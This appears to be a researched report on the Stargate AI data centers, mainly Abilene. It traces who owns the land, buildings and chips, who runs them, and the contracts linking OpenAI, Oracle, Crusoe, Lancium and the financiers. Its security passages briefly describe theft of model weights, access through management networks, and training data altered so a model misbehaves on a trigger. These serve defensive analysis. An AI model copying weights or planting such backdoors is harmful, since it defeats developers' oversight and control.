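# Who builds, owns, operates and uses OpenAI's Stargate data centers

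## Stargate, its partners and the layers of a data center

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its business partners use the name Stargate for a group of very large data centers built to train and run AI models. The first is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI uses the computers there, but other companies own the land, the buildings and the computers, and the owners don't always operate what they own. Later sites divide these roles differently.

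In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI counted seven sites in the United States in April 2026: three in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. Their planned power capacity totals more than 9 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York City. Only the Abilene site was running then, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts, with about half of its eight buildings operating.

### Training clusters and model weights

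A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers train it by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly making small adjustments to an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, so that its output improves. The job is far too large for one chip, so developers spread it over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. A frontier training cluster consists of these chips and the fast network that lets them work as a single machine. Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to figures from the site's developer, Crusoe, that Epoch AI used. OpenAI reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

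Almost all the value of a training run ends up in the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A thief could run the model on other hardware, take as long as they liked to look for its weaknesses, and retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. The developer could not switch the copy off. A rival company or a foreign government might want the weights for any of these uses, or to save the cost of training.

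A saboteur can do harm without copying anything. Cutting the power or cooling stops the training run and may damage the chips, though developers save their progress at intervals and can usually restart from the last saved point. Secretly altering the training data, code or weights could do more lasting harm. The model might be slightly worse than it should be, or misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and the developer might not notice for a long time.

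A person inside the building could remove a drive or attach a device to a server. Encryption protects a stolen drive as long as the thief lacks the keys, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so control of a running server is worth more to a thief than a stolen drive. An attacker might gain that control without visiting the Texas site, through the management network, a separate network that technicians use to start, update and repair servers beneath their operating systems. A saboteur could also get in through the building-control network, which runs power, cooling, doors and cameras. A site's security therefore depends on several companies that do different jobs.

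### The roles, and the trouble with "operate"

| Role | What the company does | What the role tends to give access to |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns the ground and often the electrical connection, and leases them to a developer | The wider site and its power supply |
| Building owner | Holds the data center buildings, often through a joint venture, and collects rent | Whatever entry rights the lease reserves for the landlord |
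| Facility operator | Keeps a building's power, cooling and safety systems running | The building and its control network |
| Compute operator | Installs and runs the servers, the networks between them and the cloud software | The servers, both by hand and over the network |
| End user | Runs its models on the machines; at these sites, OpenAI | Its own models and data, plus any rights over the servers that its contract grants |

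One company can fill more than one of these roles, and any company can hire contractors to do its work. The developer that builds a site may stay on as part-owner, facility operator, or both. The chips may have a different owner from the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site where Oracle, a software and cloud company, owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Cloud providers generally run the machines they own, but ownership alone does not establish who holds the administrator passwords.

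The word "operate" is confusing in public statements about Stargate because it can mean running the building or running the computers. S&P Global (2025), for example, wrote that Oracle would operate the Abilene data center, which could mean either. Accounts of the campus in Milam County, Texas, seem to conflict. According to Epoch AI, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building and operating it. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI would design and operate a Texas data center owned by SoftBank. The terms of the deal indicate that this is almost certainly the same campus. The accounts can both be right if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the computers or picks someone else to run them. This is a reasonable guess, but neither account defines "operate".

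The difference matters a lot for security, because a facility operator's technicians may work within reach of the servers every day without a login to any of them, while a compute operator's administrators may fully control the servers from an office in another state.

### Leases and cloud contracts

These companies work together under four kinds of contract. A ground lease lets a developer use land, usually for decades. The developer constructs buildings at its own expense and owns them during the lease, while the landowner keeps ownership of the land and collects rent.

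A building lease typically gives the tenant a data center with power and cooling in place, which the tenant fills with its own servers. Oracle has a 15-year lease of this sort at Abilene from owners that include Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. The technology writer M.G. Siegler described the whole chain in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, drawing on Financial Times reporting from May 2025. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and lease the computing power to OpenAI.

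That last step is a cloud contract, in which the customer pays to use, over a network, computers that the provider houses and maintains. The customer rents no space and gets only the access and inspection rights it has negotiated. Siegler calls OpenAI's arrangement a sublease, which fairly describes where the money goes, but a true sublease would also give OpenAI possession of the rooms and normally a large say over who enters them. Journalists and companies use "lease" for land, buildings and time on a chip, so the word is nearly as ambiguous as "operate".

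In a direct lease, OpenAI rents the building from its owner, with no cloud provider in between. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported one such deal in August 2026. OpenAI can run the servers with its own staff or hire a company to do it, so a direct lease does not show who the compute operator is.

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. Suppose OpenAI has a cloud contract with Oracle at a site where Oracle rents the building from another company, and OpenAI wants background checks on everyone who enters a machine room. OpenAI can demand the checks from Oracle, but to cover the building owner's guards and electricians it needs a flow-down clause, a term that makes Oracle impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. Those suppliers may have to pass it on to theirs. Each extra company in the chain adds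 a contract that can omit or weaken the requirement.

### The joint venture of January 2025

The original plan for Stargate was simpler, with one new company at the center. President Donald Trump announced it on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle founder Larry Ellison were beside him, Fortune (2025) reported. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement by SoftBank and OpenAI, described a company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. This company is Stargate LLC, a joint venture legally based in Delaware.

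SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, were the first shareholders, and Son became chairman. Microsoft, until then OpenAI's main supplier of computing, joined only as a technology partner, alongside Nvidia and the chip designer Arm. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had already used the name "Stargate" for their own supercomputer project, which was planned to cost about $100 billion.

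The partners did not publish their shareholdings in the January statement. Two days later, The Information reported in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* that the two companies would each invest $19 billion and hold 40 percent. That would leave at most 20 percent for Oracle, MGX and any other investors. OpenAI and SoftBank's combined $38 billion was also well short of the first $100 billion, and the plan was to raise much of the rest from lenders and outside investors.

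Altman and the joint statement both described SoftBank as having "financial responsibility" and OpenAI as having "operational responsibility". Financial responsibility presumably meant finding the money. The partners did not define operational responsibility, which could have meant choosing and designing the sites, running the buildings, running the computers, or all of these. Elsewhere in SoftBank's text, they wrote that Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would together "build and operate this computing system", which refers to the computers but does not specify what each company would do.

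The partners later disagreed for months over who would have ultimate control of the planned data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware relayed.

### A label for sites the venture does not own

As far as public reporting shows, the joint venture never owned the Abilene data center, which is widely called the first Stargate site. Builders broke ground there in June 2024, half a year before the White House announcement. In May 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted by Siegler, reported that the joint venture had not invested in the site. SoftBank also seems to have had no part in it. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At quotes a press report that SoftBank holds the Stargate trademark, but that OpenAI uses the name for Abilene and a data center in Denton, Texas, both of which went ahead without SoftBank. The press report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter for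 the claim that SoftBank was not involved.

The name Stargate has come to cover more projects over time. When they announced five more sites in September 2025, SoftBank (2025) and its partners described Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted projects with CoreWeave, a separate cloud company, toward its total. By April 2026, OpenAI was using the name for its whole long-term effort to obtain computing power. Projects in Britain, Norway and the United Arab Emirates have also carried the name, although the partners set up the venture to build in the United States. OpenAI put the British project on hold in April 2026. Microsoft took over the lease on the Norwegian site, and OpenAI planned to rent computing capacity from Microsoft instead.

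Totals for "Stargate" depend on which of these meanings the speaker intends. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. Two months earlier, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, in The Decoder, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had missed a 10-gigawatt target at the end of 2025. Both can be true, because the missed target covered only commitments through SoftBank and Oracle, while OpenAI's own count was not limited to those partners and included more than 3 gigawatts added in the previous 90 days. OpenAI's count also covers capacity it has signed for, whether or not it is running. In April, the seven US sites had only 0.6 gigawatts running, all of it at Abilene.

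The joint venture appears to do very little. According to The Decoder's summary of a February 2026 report in The Information, three people involved said that more than a year after the announcement, the venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back projects of that size for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. It then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the venture in favor of bilateral deals, and that OpenAI called Stargate an umbrella for its computing strategy, according to Tom's Hardware.

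Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment on the first. But the reports come from different newsrooms and are consistent with OpenAI's own description of Stargate. They are also consistent with the August 2026 lease, in which OpenAI rents from a SoftBank subsidiary rather than from the company OpenAI and SoftBank had founded together. Neither report describes a formal dissolution. As of early December 2026, Stargate LLC may well still exist as a legal entity, but there is no public sign that it owns or runs any of the Stargate data centers.

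## Who owns the land and buildings at Abilene

Lancium, an energy technology company from The Woodlands, Texas, owns the land under the first Stargate site. Crusoe leases part of it and builds the data centers there. A joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms finances and owns the buildings, and Oracle rents them.

### Lancium's land and power connection

The city of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium's campus in 2021. Developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency there but changed their plans after ChatGPT set off an AI boom, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). By November 2024 Lancium was leasing about 90 acres to Crusoe, which was constructing two buildings, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024).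 The leased area has presumably grown with the project, but when local officials approved an expansion to eight buildings in March 2025, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) wrote only that Crusoe was leasing "a portion" of the campus.

Lancium also owns the campus's electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium*. Lancium first built a 200-megawatt substation and was building a 1-gigawatt one in March 2025. Their combined capacity matches the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the eight buildings. The contractor Mortenson finished energizing the campus's 345-kilovolt substation, apparently the larger of the two, in March 2026. Lancium does not own the servers, but power from the Texas grid reaches them through its equipment, so a failure or an attack at the substations could interrupt a training run unless on-site generators took over in time.

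Crusoe designs the buildings and manages their construction. Several state filings list the architecture firm HKS as the designer, and DPR Construction is the contractor, according to ENR's *OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank Vow to Invest $500B for More US Data Centers*.

### How Crusoe and its partners paid for the buildings

In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the first two buildings. Its partners were Blue Owl Capital, an investment fund manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a smaller firm that advises on data center deals and invests in them. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase of six more buildings, which brought the total to $15 billion. The second phase accounts for $11.6 billion of that, a figure The Decoder also reported.

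| | First phase | Second phase | All eight buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1 and 2 | 3 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Power capacity | 206 megawatts | About 1 gigawatt | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Total financing | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15 billion |
| Construction loans | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Start of construction | June 2024 | March 2025 | |

Crusoe described the first phase as a "fully funded forward takeout". In a takeout, long-term investors buy a project from the developer or buy into it, and their money typically repays whoever paid for the construction. "Forward" means the investors commit before the building is finished, and "fully funded" presumably means they had committed the whole sum. The developer gets its capital back for the next project, and the investors get a new building with a tenant already signed. Primary's chief investment officer said the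 firm's strategy is to buy finished data centers that already earn rent so that developers can "recycle capital".

A takeout normally reduces the developer's share, so Blue Owl's funds may well own much more of the "Crusoe" buildings than Crusoe does, but the partners' announcements do not give their shareholdings. Crusoe also described its role differently between the phases. In 2024 it described the Blue Owl funds and Primary as the joint sponsors and itself as the company doing the work, while in 2025 it described itself as a sponsor as well.

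Lenders put up more than 60 percent of the $15 billion. JPMorgan Chase arranged the first construction loan, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis represented the joint venture in the deal, according to the firm's *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*. The borrower is therefore almost certainly the venture, rather than Oracle or OpenAI. A group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided the second loan, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*.

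The loan agreements are not public, but lenders to a project like this usually ask for the same kinds of security. Lancium owns the land, so the venture cannot mortgage it, but the venture can mortgage the buildings and its rights under the ground lease, assign the rent to the lenders, and pledge its shares in the companies that own the buildings. Lenders usually also want the landowner to promise to warn them and let them pay before it ends the ground lease over an unpaid bill. If the venture defaulted, the lenders could take over the ownership companies or sell them. Oracle's lease would normally continue, but with a landlord that neither Oracle nor OpenAI had chosen.

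The chips are probably outside this arrangement. In a general memo on data center finance, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb separates real estate, power and cooling infrastructure, and technology such as servers. It estimates that physical and electrical infrastructure makes up 30 to 50 percent of a typical project's capital cost. At Abilene, the venture's $15 billion for buildings is about 27 percent of the combined total for the buildings and the chips, on which Oracle planned to spend roughly $40 billion. As far as anyone outside the deal can tell, a lender that seized the buildings would not own the servers inside them.

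Oracle's rent makes the buildings worth lending against. By the time of the second loan, Oracle had committed to the entire campus under its 15-year lease. In a note to investors that is not specifically about Abilene, Blue Owl compares leases of this type to a bond issued by the tenant, with a higher yield and a building as collateral. The firm uses triple net leases, in which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, and it writes that it takes on no risk from construction, power delivery or operating costs. If the Abilene lease follows the same pattern, Blue Owl's funds mostly collect rent, and Oracle pays for running the buildings and probably has a large say in who runs them.

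### The owners in Texas state records

The partners' announcements call Oracle only a "Fortune 100" tenant and do not name the companies that own each building. Texas state records provide some of this information. Owners of larger building projects must register them with the state so that a specialist can check the plans for access by disabled people. The forms are public and list an owner, an estimated cost and planned dates. A building may have one filing for its shell and another for the fit-out, which turns the empty shell into offices and data halls.

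The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Crusoe Energy Systems as the owner for the shell of Building 3, registered in February 2025 at $292 million. The department's filing for the fit-out of Building 4, five weeks later, lists a different owner, Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, as do the filings for the fit-outs of Buildings 6 and 8. In the first phase, Abilene DC 1, LLC owns both Building 1 and Building 2.

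Crusoe and the holding company gave the same contact telephone number, so Crusoe's staff probably handled the paperwork for both. The name on the filings may have changed because Crusoe filed for Building 3 three months before the partners announced their second phase, probably before the new holding company was ready to take over the building.

These forms are good evidence of which company the applicant considered the owner on the day of filing. They do not prove title, which would take a deed or a recorded lease, and the state's review covers things like ramps and doorways. According to a notice on the department's page for Building 10, applicants "will now" have to upload county appraisal records and, if the owner is a limited liability company, its formation papers, so applicants for the earlier buildings probably did not have to. The published forms also do not show who owns companies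 such as Abilene DC 1, LLC.

The costs should be read with even more caution. At $292 million for each shell and $384 million for each fit-out, Buildings 3 to 8 would cost about $4.1 billion in total, about a third of the $11.6 billion the partners raised for them. For Building 10, the applicant listed $6.3 billion for the shell and the same amount for the fit-out, which looks like one total entered twice.

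Texas also keeps a tax registry of data centers. The state exempts certified projects from its 6.25 percent sales tax on certain equipment, which saves a lot of money for a company filling a building with chips. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas* has ten entries for the Lancium campus, which can be matched to the buildings by the names of the ownership companies. The table compares the two sets of records as of late 2026.

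| Buildings | Owner in the licensing filings | Owner in the tax registry | Occupant in the tax registry | Operators in the tax registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Abilene DC 1, LLC | Abilene DC 1, LLC, with Lancium LLC as co-owner in one entry | Oracle America Cloud Services, LLC | Oracle America, Inc. and Lancium companies |
| 3 | Crusoe Energy Systems | Abilene DC 3 LLC | Oracle America Cloud Services, LLC | Oracle America, Inc. and Lancium companies |
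| 4 to 8 | Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC (Buildings 4, 6 and 8) | A separate company for each building, Abilene DC 4 to Abilene DC 8 | Oracle America Cloud Services, LLC | Oracle America, Inc. and Lancium companies |
| 9 and 10 | Abilene DC9, LLC and Abilene DC10, LLC | The same two companies | The same two companies | Lancium LLC |

The two sets of records are consistent if the holding company owns six subsidiaries with one building each. Lenders like this arrangement because it keeps each building's debts separate, but only the companies' own documents could confirm that it is used at Abilene.

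The registry also confirms that Oracle is the tenant. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a large project can qualify when a single occupant leases space from the owner or operator. OpenAI does not appear in any of the ten entries, as one would expect if it buys computing power from Oracle and rents no space. Its absence does not show whether its staff work in the buildings, because the registry has room for only one occupant per project.

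### What Crusoe still operates

Crusoe wrote in its 2024 announcement that the first data center was being "designed, built, and operated by Crusoe". That would make Crusoe the facility operator, in the terms used here. "Operated" cannot refer to the computers, which Oracle supplies. But Crusoe wrote this before Oracle moved in, and only about two of the eight buildings. The 2025 announcement has no such sentence about the other six, although in it Primary's chief investment officer called Crusoe an operator.

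The tax registry casts some doubt on the claim. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts defines an operator as a person "who controls access to a qualified data center", whether or not that person owns the equipment. The registered operators of all eight buildings are Oracle America, Inc. and one or two Lancium companies, and Crusoe is not among them. Because registration is for tax purposes, a company that maintains the cooling under a service contract with Oracle might have no reason to register. But at several other Texas sites that Oracle occupies, the company that provides the building is also a registered operator, as the data center company DataBank is at four buildings in Red Oak, near Dallas.

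Lancium holds that position at Abilene, possibly because its first two entries took effect in May 2022, two years before Crusoe began to build. The state seems to number operators in the order they register, and the lowest numbers are missing from the Abilene entries, so some earlier operators have probably left the list. Crusoe could have been one of them.

Crusoe most likely still runs the power and cooling in Buildings 1 and 2, because it specifically said it would and nothing in the registry rules that out. The evidence is weaker for Buildings 3 to 8. Oracle may have hired Crusoe, hired another contractor or used its own staff there, and a triple net lease would allow any of these. Crusoe's role as developer is much better documented. In March 2026 it was still completing six buildings, and Oracle wrote that the two companies were "operating in lockstep" to deliver the campus, which refers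 to construction.

### The gas plant

The eight buildings share a gas-fired power plant on the site. O'Brien puts its capacity at 350 megawatts, while Kirkland & Ellis gives 300, perhaps from an earlier design. Either way, it could supply less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the campus. Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid, but on a visit in 2025 Sam Altman told reporters, "We're burning gas to run this data center." The plant may have run more in the early months, before the larger substation was ready.

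Public accounts of the deal do not make clear who operates the on-site power plant. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* describes the plant as part of the campus that the joint venture finances, so the venture, not Lancium, probably owns it. Crusoe would be a natural operator, and it is building a second plant for the expansion next door. But the venture could equally have hired a specialist, as power plant owners often do. The operator matters for security because its staff and control systems could affect the power supply to OpenAI's computers, especially during a grid failure.

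### SoftBank's absence

In July 2025 a Crusoe spokesperson told Where's Your Ed At that Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary were funding the construction through their own joint venture, and that SoftBank "is not and has not been involved" in the funding. This goes further than the May 2025 report that Stargate LLC had not invested in the site. It is also better evidence than the earlier reports from unnamed sources, because one of the three partners said it on the record.

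The newsletter's author concluded that SoftBank never had anything to do with the site, but the spokesperson's statement covered only the money for construction. SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, so some of its money may reach Oracle and the building owners through OpenAI's payments for computing. In 2026, O'Brien still called SoftBank "an investment partner" in the Abilene project but didn't describe an investment. He may have meant the wider Stargate program.

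If Crusoe's account is right, SoftBank is neither the landowner nor the landlord at Abilene, so it collects no rent and has none of the entry or inspection rights that a lease usually reserves for the owner. Its subsidiary SB Energy has a much larger role at other sites, but that role does not extend to Abilene.

### Microsoft moves in next door

By early 2026 Crusoe was preparing land for two more buildings, which it had planned for Oracle and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that satellite images showed land clearing from November 2025 and that the state filings for Buildings 9 and 10 date from December. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had pulled out and that Nvidia and Meta might take their place. Oracle called reports of problems at Abilene "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation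 reports*. But the same month, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had dropped the expansion and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", so Oracle's denial can apply only to the eight buildings already under way.

On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would build the expansion for Microsoft, with a 900-megawatt gas plant. Microsoft, which still holds about 27 percent of OpenAI, would become OpenAI's neighbor at Abilene. The campus would have ten buildings and a planned capacity of 2.1 gigawatts.

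Microsoft does not seem to have bought the new buildings. Epoch AI lists it as the owner of the chips and writes that it "acquired" the site, but state filings still list Abilene DC9, LLC and Abilene DC10, LLC as the building owners. Abilene DC9, LLC is also listed as the owner of two support buildings for the power plant, registered in June 2026. Microsoft does not appear in the tax registry's entries for Buildings 9 and 10, which currently list each ownership company as the occupant of its own building. Oracle may also have been added late to the entries for the first eight buildings, since its registration numbers suggest that it replaced earlier occupants. Microsoft will most likely rent from companies connected to Crusoe, on land that Lancium bought in 2025.

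Work on the original eight buildings has run later than planned. The partners had expected the first two to have power in the first half of 2025 and the other six by mid-2026. The first two went live in September 2025, according to Baxtel. By March 2026, Crusoe was aiming to finish the rest by the end of the year. In August, the Abilene campus still led Texas in active data center construction, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

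The state filings do not show how many buildings were finished by early December. The shell of Building 4 had reached "Inspection Complete" by November, while the fit-out of Building 8, planned for completion in June, was still at "Review Complete". Inspections can come well after a building opens, so Building 8 may already have been finished. The planned date for the shell of Building 5 was November 26, 2026. Crusoe may have finished all eight buildings on its revised schedule, but public records do not yet confirm it.

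Crusoe will continue building for Microsoft on the land beside OpenAI's running computers. In July 2026, Epoch AI expected the first Microsoft building to start operating in September 2027 and the second that November.

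## Who owns and runs the computers at Abilene, and who uses them

Oracle fills the eight original Abilene buildings with Nvidia servers, runs them on its cloud platform, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), and sells the computing power to OpenAI. It probably owns nearly all of the servers, although its filings do not break down ownership by site.

### Oracle as the compute operator

Oracle began delivering server racks in June 2025, according to *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* (Tomás). The first racks allowed early training jobs and inference (using a finished model to answer requests). *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 statement in which Oracle said "Astra-6", meaning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was trained at "our Abilene campus". Oracle owns neither the land nor the buildings, so "our" can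 only refer to its lease and its machines.

The best evidence that Oracle's own staff run those machines is Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators, which describes the company's cloud as "managed by Oracle employees within a global network of data centers". That description covers the whole cloud and does not mention Abilene, but there is no sign that Abilene is an exception. Asplund, in *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, also describes Oracle as the site's operator.

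OCI customers can rent "bare metal" servers, whole machines on which they install their own operating system. Oracle runs its cloud-control software on separate computers. If OpenAI rents its servers this way, as developers usually do for large training runs, its engineers hold the passwords to the operating system while Oracle keeps control of the hardware.

In the same annual report, Oracle warns investors about the data centers it rents from other companies, saying, "We do not control the operation of these third-party data centers". The risks it lists include power loss, break-ins and misconduct by those companies. This warning would make sense if Oracle runs the computers and someone else runs the building. It is less consistent with the Texas tax registry, which lists Oracle among the operators that control access to the eight buildings. Lawyers write risk warnings broadly to cover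 every site a company rents, so the registry is more specific evidence about Abilene, though still thin.

### Who holds title to the chips

Oracle's accounts are consistent with the 2025 report that it would spend about $40 billion on chips for Abilene. At the end of May 2026 the company had $59.6 billion of computers, network gear and similar equipment on its books, almost twice as much as a year earlier. It had another $40 billion of "construction in progress", mainly servers, network equipment and improvements to leased buildings that it had not yet put into use.

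A company's books can include equipment that belongs to someone else if the company holds it under a finance lease, a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Oracle's finance-lease assets totaled only $7.5 billion across the whole company, and some of them may be buildings. The chips in the half of the Abilene campus running in April would have cost about $20 billion, so finance leases could not have covered them all. These figures do not rule out an operating lease, a simpler kind of rental that accountants record separately.

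Oracle also uses vendor financing, in which a supplier helps customers pay for its products. If the supplier sells on credit, the buyer normally owns the goods, though the supplier may keep a claim on them until it is paid. If it leases them out, the supplier remains the owner. In its November statement, Oracle did not say which kind it uses or where.

OpenAI may own some of the chips, but the evidence is indirect. In its results for the quarter to February 2026, Oracle reported that in most of its new large AI contracts, the customer either pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or buys the chips itself and supplies them to Oracle. Oracle described the next quarter's contracts in the same way, and The Next Web put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware at $75 billion in total. Oracle would own the chips it bought with prepayments, but a customer that supplies its own chips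 presumably still owns them. These contracts came months after Oracle had begun to install servers at Abilene and after it had apparently signed its largest deal with OpenAI, so they are more likely to concern other customers or later sites.

Who owns the servers matters less for daily security at Abilene than it would elsewhere, because the likely owner also runs them. It matters more before the servers arrive and after OpenAI stops using them. Oracle stores some equipment in other companies' warehouses and staging facilities, where it acknowledges a risk of theft and break-ins, and a saboteur could tamper with a server there before it reached Texas. When OpenAI's contract ends, the owner keeps the servers, and their drives may still hold OpenAI's data unless the contract requires someone to wipe or destroy them.

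### Counting the chips

Crusoe wrote in its May 2025 announcement that each building would "operate up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 GPUs, the graphics processing units that do most of the calculation in AI. Taken literally, that means up to 3.6 million GPUs per building and 28.8 million across the campus. Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to all its AI customers since the end of May, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to deliver 28.8 million.

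The power supply also rules out the literal reading. A rack of this type draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them would need 6.5 gigawatts, more than five times the amount planned for all eight buildings.

| What "50,000" counts | GPUs per building | GPUs in eight buildings | Power for the racks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks | 3.6 million | 28.8 million | 52 gigawatts |
| GB200 modules | 100,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 gigawatts |
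| Single GPUs | 50,000 | 400,000 | 0.7 gigawatts |

Crusoe almost certainly meant 50,000 chips per building and used the rack's name by mistake. Eight buildings would then hold 400,000 chips, the number in both press reports that Siegler quotes, from the Financial Times and The Information.

The meaning of "chip" is still somewhat unclear. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, so the 400,000 "GB200 chips" the Financial Times reported could mean 800,000 GPUs. The price partly supports this, since $40 billion for 400,000 chips is $100,000 each, a lot for a single GPU, although the total may include network equipment and other parts. But 800,000 GPUs would need more power than the campus is due to have, even before cooling.

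The best estimate for the finished Abilene campus is about 400,000 GPUs, which is consistent with Oracle's September results. Oracle added 850 megawatts of data center capacity in the quarter and delivered 300,000 GPUs over roughly the same period, or about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts would provide 3 kilowatts per GPU with 400,000 GPUs, but only 1.5 with 800,000. Oracle may put newer chips in the last buildings, which would change the estimate.

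### The reported $300 billion contract

Oracle has confirmed that it has a contract with OpenAI but not how much it is worth. On the *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in September 2025, Oracle's Safra Catz named OpenAI first in a list of AI companies that had signed "significant cloud contracts". Oracle's backlog, the value of work customers have ordered but not yet received, had just risen by $317 billion in three months to $455 billion.

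Press reports put the OpenAI contract at about $300 billion over five years, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* looked for that figure in Oracle's filings and in both companies' own statements but didn't find it. The closest match was a June 30, 2025 Oracle filing about a contract with an unnamed customer that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. The reported figure averages $60 billion a year, about twice that. The two companies may have enlarged the deal over the summer, or the filing may describe only part of it. The $300 billion figure is credible, mainly because Oracle's backlog could hardly have grown so much in one quarter without a contract of about that size, but it remains an estimate.

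Only part of the money is for Abilene. Oracle and OpenAI plan another 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere, so Abilene would provide only about a fifth of the combined capacity. Oracle's November statement refers to "our contract with OpenAI", in the singular, and then discusses progress at Abilene. This suggests that one contract covers all the sites, though Abilene could have a separate one.

By late 2026 investors were asking whether Oracle could afford to build the data centers. On November 20, a minute after the US stock markets closed, Oracle posted that it had "secured all the funding" it needed for the OpenAI contract, and that any coming media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". It didn't name any reports. Oracle had raised $20 billion earlier that month, about half in stock and half in debt. Three days after the post, it issued the same text as a press release.

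The statement is about whether Oracle can pay for the equipment. It doesn't address Faisal's other worry, that OpenAI may not be able to keep paying Oracle. OpenAI's ability to do so is still mostly untested. According to Cape Fear Advisors, no customer accounted for as much as 10 percent of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, so less than $6.7 billion came from OpenAI.

### From OpenAI to the landowner

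| Contract | Parties | What is on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | OpenAI and Oracle | Oracle confirms it; the press reports the length and value |
| Building lease | Oracle and the owners of the buildings | The press reports a 15-year term; Texas lists Oracle as the occupant |
| Ground lease | Crusoe or the building owners, and Lancium | Local officials confirm that Crusoe leases part of the campus |
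| Facility services | Crusoe, and either Oracle or the building owners | Inferred from Crusoe's 2024 statement that it operates the first data center |

OpenAI's only known contract at Abilene is with Oracle, so any rule OpenAI sets for Crusoe's technicians would have to reach them through a flow-down clause, which requires a company to pass the rule on to the next company in the chain of contracts. A rule for the guards at Lancium's substations would also have to pass through the building owners. The contracts are private, so an outsider cannot tell which rules, if any, the companies pass on.

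Another problem is that some of the agreements predate OpenAI's contract. Crusoe had land from Lancium and a tenant for the first two buildings in 2024, while the OpenAI contract seems to have entered Oracle's backlog in summer 2025. Those agreements could not have included requirements that OpenAI had not yet made. They may have a general clause that obliges everyone to follow the tenant's reasonable security rules, or the companies may have amended them since. Otherwise, Lancium and the building owners could refuse a new rule or charge for it.

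OpenAI may also have signed an agreement directly with Crusoe, bypassing Oracle. On large projects, the final user sometimes gets a confidentiality agreement with the builder, or a right to enforce certain terms of a contract between two other companies. Such an agreement could easily exist without the public knowing.

According to Siegler, Microsoft at one point planned to rent the servers from Oracle and pass them on to OpenAI, but decided against taking on the cost. Under that arrangement, OpenAI's demands would have had to go through Microsoft before reaching Oracle.

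### Removing a contractor from a live building

Suppose OpenAI learns that an electrician has been photographing server racks in a building where a training run is under way, and it wants the electrician removed. The electrician works for a subcontractor that Crusoe hired.

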